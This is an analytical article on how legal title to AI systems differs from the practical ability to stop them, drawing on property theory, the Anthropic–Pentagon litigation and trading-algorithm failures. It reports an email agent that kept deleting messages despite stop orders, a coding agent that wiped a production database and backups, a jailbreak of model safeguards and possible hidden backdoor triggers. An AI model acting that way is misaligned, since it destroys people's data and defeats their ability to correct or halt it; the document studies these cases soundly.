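# Legal ownership and operational control of AI systems

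## What it means to own an AI system and what it means to control one

Legal ownership of an AI system, or title, is the set of legal rights a person has over it, including the rights to use it, exclude others from it and dispose of it. Operational control is the practical ability to stop a running system, or change what it does, soon enough to affect the outcome. The same person often has both. For example, someone who writes a program and runs it on a laptop can also close it. Ownership and control are less closely connected for AI systems, because one system may consist of parts that belong to several companies, and copies of it may run on machines its owner has never seen. Many systems also now work as AI agents, which are models connected to tools and accounts so that they can take actions as well as produce text. An owner may therefore have the full legal right to halt a system but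 be unable to do so.

A small accident in February 2026 illustrates the problem. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she had told it to confirm with her before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it began deleting messages from her inbox in bulk and continued while she sent it instant messages ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote afterwards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, the step in which an agent shortens its record of a long session so that the model can still read it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling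 the agent that it would not stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

Nothing in the episode puts Yue's rights in doubt. The computer and the correspondence were hers, and she had the right to end the program whenever she liked, but she could not exercise that right until she reached the Mac mini.

### The parts of an AI system and who can own them

"AI system" can refer to at least six things, each of which can have a different owner. The right-hand column below describes the usual position for a hosted model, which runs on machines belonging to its developer or the developer's cloud provider and is accessed by users over a network.

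| Part | What it is | Who usually has the rights when the model is hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | The developer, with whatever protection copyright or trade secrecy law gives |
| Surrounding code | The software that passes tasks to the model and passes its commands to tools | The company that sells the agent |
| Hardware | The machines on which the model and the code run | The host, often a cloud company |
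| Accounts and credentials | The logins and keys with which the agent acts on other systems | The user, under contracts with the companies that issue them |
| Running copy | The process at work on some machine at a given moment | The host or the seller; the user has a claim to a service |
| Outputs | The text, code and other results | Whoever the contract names, if the law recognises an owner at all |

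An accident at PocketOS, a company that provides software to car rental businesses, involved most of these parts. In April 2026 PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, on its live systems. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had production-level access to infrastructure belonging to a fourth company, Railway, and deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds with a single command to Railway. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. PocketOS owned the data but had only permission to use the tool, the model and the machines, which all came from other companies.

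A private person who pays a monthly fee for a hosted agent may own even less. The weights, the code and the hardware belong to others. The account is a promise of service, which the provider can usually suspend on terms it wrote. Even title to the outputs may be uncertain. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) argues that when a person and an agent build on each other's work over many steps, it is often impossible in practice to say which of them contributed what, which makes legal rules that depend on attribution hard to apply. The argument concerns creative work and would matter less for, say, a spreadsheet of invoices.

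An agent can start other agents, which makes it harder still to say who owns a running copy. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns agents that are created without an owner's instruction. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, disagrees and thinks existing property doctrines can assign them to someone. One example is accession, which gives the owner of one thing ownership of something connected to it. If Fagan is right, every such agent that someone can trace has an owner, though that owner might not know the agent exists.

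### What an owner has

The classic list of what ownership includes comes from the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré. His essay "Ownership" (1961) treated ownership as the greatest interest in a thing that a mature legal system recognises, and divided it into eleven "incidents":

- the right to possess, which is a claim to have exclusive control of the thing and to keep it;
- the right to use it;
- the right to manage it, by deciding who else may use it and how;
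- the right to the income from it, such as rent or licence fees;
- the right to the capital, which covers selling the thing, using it up or destroying it;
- the right to security, so that others cannot ordinarily take it without the owner's consent;
- transmissibility, so that the owner's successors can take it over;
- absence of term, meaning that the owner's interest does not expire on a set date;
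- the duty to prevent harm, which forbids the owner to use the thing to hurt others and requires the owner to keep other people from doing so;
- liability to execution, meaning that creditors can reach the thing to satisfy the owner's debts;
- residuary character, so that when a lease or other lesser interest ends, the rights return to the owner.

Honoré did not require all eleven incidents of ownership in every case. A landlord still owns a flat while a tenant lives in it, and a company that rents out a server still owns the server.

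The right to possess and the right to manage are the closest to operational control, but neither amounts to it. A right to possess is a claim to have control, and an owner whose laptop has been stolen still has that claim in full. A right to manage makes the owner's decision legally binding, whether or not the machine receives it.

Unlike most items on Honoré's list of the features of ownership, the duty to prevent harm is a burden. An owner can fulfill it only with some practical control over the thing owned, which Honoré's scheme does not guarantee. For example, an owner who has lost the password to a harmful program still has the duty.

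Philosophers of property disagree about whether such a list describes one idea or a set of separate entitlements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "Bundle Theory", on which a person's property is whatever entitlements the law grants in a given case, with the view that ownership has a real content shared by many legal systems, at least for land and movable goods. AI systems seem to fit Bundle Theory better, because they have many parts and involve many contracts. The choice matters little here, since the ability to switch something off is not part of ownership under either theory.

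### Rights against people and abilities over things

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers and judges kept confusing legal relations with the physical and mental facts that give rise to them. A striking example was the word "property", which people used for a piece of land and then, without noticing, for somebody's legal interest in it.

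Hohfeld sorted legal relations into four pairs. A right, in his strict sense, is a claim that another person do something or refrain from it, and the other person has the matching duty. In his example, X's right that Y stay off X's land is equivalent to Y's duty to X to stay off. A privilege is freedom from a duty, and the other person has no claim. A power is the ability to change legal relations, for instance by selling something, and whoever is exposed to the change has a "liability". An immunity is freedom from someone else's power, and that other person has a "disability".

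A company that owns a server on which an agent is running has a right that strangers keep out of the server. It has the privilege of turning the server off, since it owes nobody a duty to leave it on. It also has the power to sell the server and an immunity against anyone else selling it. If the only employee who knew the password dies and the server is in a data centre in another country, the company still has all four, even though it may be unable to turn the server off.

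Hohfeld observed that the word "power" is especially likely to cause mistakes because law borrowed it from the physical world. He distinguished an owner's legal power to sell from the physical power to do what a sale requires, and both from the privilege of doing those things. A landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z can still make a valid sale to Z but, as against Y, has no privilege to do so. Someone may likewise have full legal power over an AI system but lack physical power over it.

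*Some Reflections on Ownership in English Law* (*Canadian Bar Review*, 1941) concludes that ownership is a relation between persons. It gives the example of a customer who buys a ring in a jeweller's window and leaves it there. After the sale, the jeweller owes the customer the same duties that the customer previously owed the jeweller. The sale of a trained model can work the same way. Title can pass from one company to another by contract while the same people keep the same passwords to every machine that holds the weights.

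Hohfeld went further, with the contested claim that every legal relation joins exactly two people. On this view, an owner's right against the whole world is a vast collection of separate rights, one against each other person. Sreenivasan (2024), in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, notes that even Hohfeld's admirers find this one of the odder parts of his account. Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, objects that it misses how distinguishing rights in a thing from rights against particular people helps us think and act. The objection has some force, since a passer-by can leave a parked car alone without knowing whose it is. But even if ownership is fundamentally a relation between a person and a thing, it is still a relation of entitlement, and being entitled to a machine does not give its owner the practical ability to turn it off.

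### Possession, authority and responsibility

Discussions of AI tend to confuse ownership with possession, which is closer to operational control. *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights* (Hodgson, 2015) follows a long legal tradition in using "possession" for control of a resource, with or without any right to it, and "property" only for rights that a legal authority backs. A thief, for example, has possession of stolen goods but no property in them. Even so, different parties can possess the hardware and have operational control of the system. An administrator can stop a program on a server hundreds of miles away, while a host with the server in its own building may be able to cut the power but not alter an encrypted program running on it.

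Some economists would reject the distinction between property and possession, or at least its importance. Hodgson criticizes several of them, including Armen Alchian and Yoram Barzel, whose accounts of property rights concentrate on possession, and Ludwig von Mises, for whom ownership in economics meant having the goods. Some writers in this tradition use "economic rights" to mean something close to a capacity to control, and regard legal rights as secondary. On that usage, an owner who can no longer stop an AI system no longer owns it in the sense these writers treat as primary, and ownership without control looks like a contradiction. Hodgson replies that calling de facto control a "right" is misleading and hides what legal institutions add, such as the ability to borrow money against what one owns. A more practical reason to keep the distinction for AI systems is that courts, creditors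 and injured people will still look for whoever has title after control is lost.

Authority is permission to give orders or to act on someone's behalf. Hohfeld thought the word was ambiguous because lawyers used it both for the events by which one person authorises another and for the resulting legal powers. An engineer may have authority to shut down a system she does not own. People also say they have given an AI agent authority when they have only given it a password, though software may not meet the legal definition of an agent.

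Responsibility concerns who must answer for harm, and whoever is responsible may neither own nor control the system. Mukherjee and Chang expect AI agents to make responsibility harder to assign, because control shifts between person and machine during a task. Assigning responsibility well would still not stop a system partway through a task.

### The five conditions of operational control

A person has operational control of an AI system when five conditions hold. Each can fail separately.

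- Access to the machines or keys. A company that has lost the login to the cloud account where its agent runs does not have it.
- Reach over every running copy. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot reach the copies on strangers' computers.
- Knowledge of what the system is doing. In early 2026 an attack on the coding assistant Cline put a rogue copy of OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their users' consent.
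- Time to act. PocketOS had nine seconds.
- A system that obeys, or that someone can cut off. Yue's agent ignored her messages, and from her phone she could not cut it off.

The conditions apply to a particular person at a particular moment. Yue lacked control at her phone but had it once she reached the Mac mini, where she could end the agent's processes whether or not it obeyed her. This let her stop the agent, but she still had not got it to follow her instruction. Control is also a matter of degree, since an owner may be able to shut a system down but not correct it, or may be able to correct it only after it has done some damage.

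Someone other than the owner can have more control over an AI system than the owner does. Krebs on Security reports that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw installations whose administrative pages were exposed to the open internet. An intruder who got into a misconfigured one could read every credential the agent used, send messages in the owner's name, and filter what the owner saw of the agent's activity. The owner would still have legal title to the system but might not know that anything was wrong.

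### The argument that title does not confer control

The case for separating ownership from control can now be put in four steps:

1. Ownership is a set of rights against other persons.
2. Such rights produce operational control only when the five conditions hold.
3. Each of the five conditions can fail while title is intact.
4. Title alone therefore does not confer operational control.

The opening claim is Hohfeld's, and the objections to it have little effect on the argument. Anyone who prefers to call ownership a relation to a thing can replace "rights against other persons" with "legal entitlements" without changing the reasoning.

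The claim that rights need the five conditions is nearly true by definition, since the conditions define operational control. But it does highlight that a right takes effect through other people, by giving them a reason, backed by the courts, to hand over a password, unlock a building or press a button. An owner may therefore be able to control a system indirectly if the person who owes the duty has access to it, but the right can't provide control if nobody has access.

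The argument therefore depends mostly on the factual claim that the conditions can fail while title survives. The incidents above support it. Yue still legally owned her computer during the minutes when she could not stop what it was doing, and PocketOS owned its database throughout the nine seconds. Fagan gives an opposite, hypothetical case in which an automated newsletter with its own payment system could go on publishing and paying its bills after every record of its owners had disappeared, when nobody could say who had title.

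Holding legal title to an AI system is not enough to control it, though its owner may still have control nearly all the time.

### The reply that ownership usually brings control

Defenders of ownership can accept every step of the argument and still think it misleading, because people ordinarily come to control things through legal title. A buyer can require the seller to deliver. An owner can recover a stolen machine, dismiss an employee who refuses to hand over the passwords, and sue a contractor who locks the system. Owners can also use their legal powers in advance, by choosing where a system runs, keeping the keys, and refusing to sign a hosting contract that lacks a way to stop the system. Hodgson argues more generally, against von Mises, that law justifies the holding of a thing and also, through authority and expectation, strengthens the holder's actual ability to use and keep it.

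Yue's case supports this reply at least as well as it supports the argument. She was able to stop the agent because it was running on her own computer, which she could get to, and no one had the right to prevent her. If the same agent had been running on a company's servers, she would have needed the company's stop button or its help.

The second part of the reply is that the law can require owners to get the control they lack. The duty to prevent harm, which Honoré includes in ownership, already gives some support to this. A legislature could go further and make it an offence to run certain systems without a working means of stopping them. The holder of legal title would then have to install and maintain one. An owner could still end up without control, but usually only after breaking the law.

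The reply is right about most software most of the time, and showing that ownership and control can separate is not enough to show that anyone should worry. Its weakness is that legal routes to control take time and depend on another party being able to act. A lawsuit to recover a password may take months, which an owner can tolerate if the system runs payroll but not if it is deleting a database. The reply also covers some kinds of owner better than others. Someone who owns the hardware can generally turn it off. An owner of weights has claims against people who copy them, but those claims are of little use if the copiers are unknown or abroad. A subscriber to a hosted agent has a contract with whoever can turn it off.

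## Access: why the same owner can switch off one copy of a model and not another

Access, the first of the five conditions of operational control, depends on where a copy of a model runs, so an owner can have access to one copy but not another. One evening in June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, switched off two models for all its customers. The same year, it told two federal courts it could not switch off the copies of Claude the Pentagon was using. Neither dispute was about who owned the models.

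### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the directive came from the Commerce Department, and that Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards to keep users away from its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. It thought the technique too minor to justify recalling a product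 that hundreds of millions of people could use, but it complied.

The directive concerned only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. The only reason it gave was "to ensure compliance". Anthropic may have been unable to tell which of its customers were foreign, but it did not say so. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that requests also reach a model through internal tools and autonomous agents. If a company's software automatically forwards a foreign employee's request, the law may treat that as an export. Anthropic could stop all use of the models at once, but stopping only the forbidden use would have required information about the people behind each request.

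Customers had no part in the decision. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that the programmer Simon Willison logged one last successful call to Fable 5 before the service began returning "404", the standard web error for "not found". Vercel, whose gateway passes its customers' requests on to AI models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it did not know whether access would return.

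Access partly returned on 1 July, nineteen days later. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic first restored Fable 5 on its own programming interface, its coding tool Claude Code and other platforms it controlled. EAIWorld's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic was still working to restore access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organizations that the government had approved.

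### Who holds the machines, the keys and the updates

The slower return on other companies' clouds suggests that Anthropic could act alone on its own platforms but needed help elsewhere. This is weak evidence, since legal checks or commercial arrangements could also have caused the delay. But the explanation fits the way companies supply models, because access to a copy depends on who runs the machines that hold the weights, who has the administrators' keys, and who can deliver a new version.

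In a hosted service, the developer and its cloud provider keep all of this, and customers never receive the weights. The developer can cancel one customer's access key, withdraw the model from everyone, or offer a different version under the same name.

A customer may instead use the model through its own account with a cloud company. The cloud company runs the machines and checks the customer's credentials, while the customer decides which of its systems may call the model. The developer may be able to withdraw the model directly, or it may have to ask the cloud company to do so, depending on their agreement and the technical setup.

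An isolated network has no connection to the outside, so someone has to bring the weights in, and the developer cannot send commands to the model or receive reports of what it is doing. The administrators inside control access to every machine, and the model is updated only when they install a new version.

The table below shows what each party can normally stop. The developer trained the model, the host runs the machines, the deployer put the model into use, and the user gives it tasks. One organization may have several of these roles.

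| Party | Hosted service | Customer's cloud account | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use by one customer or by all | New supply, and existing use if the cloud company cooperates or has given it the means | Supply of future versions only |
| Host | Everything on its machines, though stopping it may breach a contract | The customer's account and the machines behind it | Everything on its machines; the host is often the deployer or its contractor |
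| Deployer | Its own organization's use | Its own organization's use | Every copy on the network |
| User | The task in hand, if the software has a working stop button | The same | The same |

The developer may have the same rights in the weights in all three arrangements. It has even less control when the public has downloaded the model.

### The Pentagon's copies of Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used a special set of models, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow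 "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions and announced that he would designate it a supply chain risk.

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the government's technical case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change how it behaved, in the middle of a military operation. In his view, the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

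Michael also relied on the fact that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which he took as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

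Michael's worry would have been well founded if the Pentagon had been using an ordinary hosted service. The June suspension later showed how quickly a developer can withdraw one. Whether Claude Gov was exposed in the same way was a question of fact, and Anthropic answered it with sworn declarations:

- Anthropic's role in deployment ended when it provided the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor.
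- After that, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model.
- A deployed model was static. Anthropic could not patch it like ordinary software and had to train a complete replacement.
- Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it for use, and Anthropic did not supervise those tests.
- Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them and the monitor could not intervene.

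The two prohibitions were therefore promises in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see whether the Pentagon was keeping them.

Judge Rita Lin accepted this account on 27 August 2026. She wrote in her order that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access", meaning backdoor access to a deployed model. The government had by then retreated from that part of its case and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that the designation before her was invalid. Her finding about access rests on evidence that the government did not rebut, not on an inspection of the systems. But the government had those systems and a strong reason to contradict Anthropic if it could.

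The Pentagon could always have stopped its own use of Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes Lin's remark in an earlier ruling, from March, that if the Pentagon's security concerns were real it "could just stop using Claude". Civilian agencies did so within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the President's order, and Homeland Security's leaders called for firewall blocks. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. An agency may be able to cut off a model quickly, but it needs a replacement for any work that depends on that model.

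### What the appeals court decided

Anthropic had also challenged a designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The ruling did not settle whether Anthropic could reach the Pentagon's copies. Later that month, Anthropic told the court that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch" for it, Axios reported.

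At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that they suggested the unpredictability of AI, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might be reason enough to see a risk. Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted. An unpredictable model would be a real problem for an army even if its developer no longer existed.

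The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. He responded to the point that Anthropic had no kill switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California order describes one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem.

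Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", meant something subversive and deceptive, and that the law did not cover a contractor who openly enforced restrictions on how its product was used. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

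The two courts reached opposite results but disagreed little about access. The law in the California case defines the risk as an adversary's sabotage or subversion of a system, and Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that narrower definition. The majority's answer about new versions also did not depend on Anthropic having access to a copy already running.

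Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case there, and on 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

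### Leverage over a copy the vendor cannot reach

A vendor that can't access a customer's network can still withhold updates, stop providing support, or decline to renew the contract. In a D.C. Circuit brief supporting the government, the America First Policy Institute argued that a vendor's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. On this view, the absence of a kill switch matters little, because a customer that depends on the vendor will have to take its demands into account.

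AFPI is right that dependence is a risk a sensible buyer would plan for, but it mostly describes leverage, the ability to influence people by giving or withholding something they want. A vendor with leverage still needs the customer to give in. In June, Fable 5 stopped whether or not its users agreed, but if Anthropic had withheld everything it could from the Pentagon, the installed copies of Claude Gov would have kept running until someone at the Pentagon or one of its contractors turned them off.

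A vendor's leverage also works slowly and can fail. A model without updates falls behind over months, so withholding them won't stop an operation planned for tonight. In February Anthropic refused the terms on offer, and the Pentagon dropped it as a supplier. Hegseth had already told the company that there were many other vendors. He also used the government's own leverage by threatening to keep Anthropic from working with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon.

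Some kinds of withholding do amount to control. A developer could supply a model that runs only with a digital license that expires every week. If the developer refused to renew the license, the copy would stop working within a week, without any decision by the customer. A developer could also build in a kill switch that needs no connection, by training the model to fail on a certain date or when it meets a certain phrase. Michael's memorandum raised the possibility of hidden backdoors, but Lin found nothing in the record to explain how one would work, or why the Pentagon's own tests would miss it. Tests can't entirely rule out a hidden trigger, whether the model comes from Anthropic or from the company that replaces it.

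Refusals that a developer trains into a model are a harder case, because every copy has them. When a Claude model on an isolated network declines a task, its developer has influenced that refusal, perhaps a year earlier, much as a manufacturer does by fitting a speed limiter to a truck. But the developer can't respond to events by making the refusals stricter or stopping the copy. The Pentagon could stop a copy of Claude Gov at any time but could not simply order it to do what it had been trained to refuse. Neither the developer nor the Pentagon had full operational control of the running copy, although the Pentagon had much more.

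After a ruling for the government, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "operational control" belonged to the President and the Department of War, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. He was talking about who should decide how the military fights. A contract that required the Pentagon to call Anthropic for permission would have given the company a say in that, which is a serious objection to such a term. But it would not have let Anthropic stop the software. If an officer had skipped the call, Claude would have run anyway, and Anthropic might never have found out.

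Defenders of ownership can point out that Anthropic accepted this position. It could have offered the Pentagon only a hosted service and kept control of access, although a military buyer would probably have refused to run classified work that way. As the owner, Anthropic had the right to decide whether to deliver a copy. Once it had done so, it could make that decision again only for the next version.

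## Time: trading algorithms that outran their owners

Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon's copies of Claude because other organizations ran the machines. An owner that runs its own machines can also fail to stop a system in time, if the damage comes faster than anyone can work out what to switch off. This happened to Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. Knight owned the faulty program and the servers, its engineers were at work, and nobody disputed its right to stop trading. It still took 45 minutes to stop and lost more than $460 million. The program was conventional trading software, far simpler than a modern AI agent.

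### What happened at Knight Capital

The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. When its routing program, SMARS, received a customer's order, called a "parent" order, it sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until the customer had the shares.

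The fault dated back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors that was due to begin on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

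From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending child orders for shares the customers had already received.

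Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts as soon as the market opened. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. Their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits on each account, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The engineers searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so new orders triggered it there too.

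SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in another 74. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### The cost of each minute

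A simple formula describes losses of this kind:

L = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Here L is the total loss and r is the loss per minute. The three times are how long the owner takes to detect the problem, to decide what to do, and to act. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. If the rate was constant, an earlier stop would have had these effects:

| When SMARS stops | Loss | Saving |
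|---|---|---|
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $460 million | None |
| After 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| After 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| When the account reaches its $2 million limit, after about a second | Under $0.2 million | Almost everything |

The last row uses the $2 million maximum position that Knight had set for the account where the unwanted trades collected. Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop an order. Its unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so at a steady pace they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

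The constant rate is a simplification. Knight lost money because it had to get rid of positions it did not want, and large positions are harder to sell without moving the price. The failed repair also spread the fault to more servers partway through. Both suggest that Knight lost less per minute early on than later, in which case a five-minute cut-off would have saved even more than $409 million.

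Knight went wrong in the second of these three parts. Its staff noticed a problem almost at once but spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause, which they did not need to know to disconnect the router. The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers had needed "clear guidance" about when to cut a malfunctioning system off from the market. A firm that settles this beforehand can make the second part very short.

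The formula can also give the longest delay an owner can tolerate. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its desks mistakenly used test data for live trading. To keep the August 2012 loss down to that amount, it would have had to stop SMARS within 44 seconds. Well-drilled staff might sometimes manage that, but a firm could not sensibly rely on them to do so.

The formula only works for damage that builds up over time. A faster reaction would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single command that had to be blocked before it ran.

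### Automatic limits and kill functions

American law already required Knight to block bad orders before they left the firm. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and Knight had to comply from July 2011. The rule requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges, or give customers access to them, to have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and any order that would take the broker or a customer over a preset financial limit. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, these controls must work automatically and before the trade.

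The text of the rule, which Nasdaq reproduces, also puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker's customers may trade through its connection using their own software, so without this term the broker could be answerable for orders while someone else decided which ones to block.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but did not compare the orders entering it with those leaving it. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale told other brokers that the case called for controls that halt a system "in response to its own aberrant behavior".

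A person with a switch has to notice a problem, decide that it is serious enough to stop trading, and find the right switch, all while the system keeps trading. A pre-trade limit checks each order against a number before the order goes out. Checking and blocking an order takes a fraction of a second, and nobody has to understand the fault first. This matters more the faster a system loses money. With a human switch, a system that trades ten times as fast loses about ten times as much before it stops. A limit on the firm's total position caps the position at the same size at either speed.

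An owner who uses an automatic limit still controls the algorithm, but does so in advance, by choosing the number. The refusals that a developer trains into a model are also set in advance, but a broker can change its limit at any time. The owner has to guess beforehand what a mistake will look like, and may set the limit so tight that it blocks good trades on a busy day or so loose that it lets errors through.

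Firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union must have both kinds of control. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm to have "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue where it trades. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

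A kill function has a narrower effect than its name suggests. It cancels orders that nobody has filled yet, but it does not reverse trades, and whether a mistaken trade binds the owner is a question of contract law, as in the Singapore case Quoine v B2C2. Nor does canceling today's orders stop a program from sending more. The regulation therefore has further requirements:

- limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends;
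- alerts to staff within five seconds of an event;
- arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market;
- a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

The throttle closely matches the problem at Knight, where SMARS filled the same orders again and again. The five-second alert would have helped less, because Knight lost about $850,000 every five seconds on average, and someone would still have had to decide what to do after the alert.

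### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A trader's error in London on 2 May 2022 tested these rules, which Britain had kept after leaving the EU. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Because a data feed was down, one box on the screen showed minus 58 million, about what the trader expected to see.

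Citi's software displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that allowed it. Hard blocks, which traders could not override, stopped $248 billion of the orders. Citi's trading system rejected another $7 billion, then began selling the rest in small pieces. As it sold, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion, leaving about $25 billion free to trade.

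The people monitoring the orders did much worse. The system produced 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds of the start, at 8:56. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass the alerts on while it called colleagues and checked the news to find out why European markets were falling. At 9:07 the trader saw a strange figure in a risk report, traced it to the basket and, after several attempts, canceled the orders at 9:10:30. A separate monitoring team emailed a warning at 9:31.

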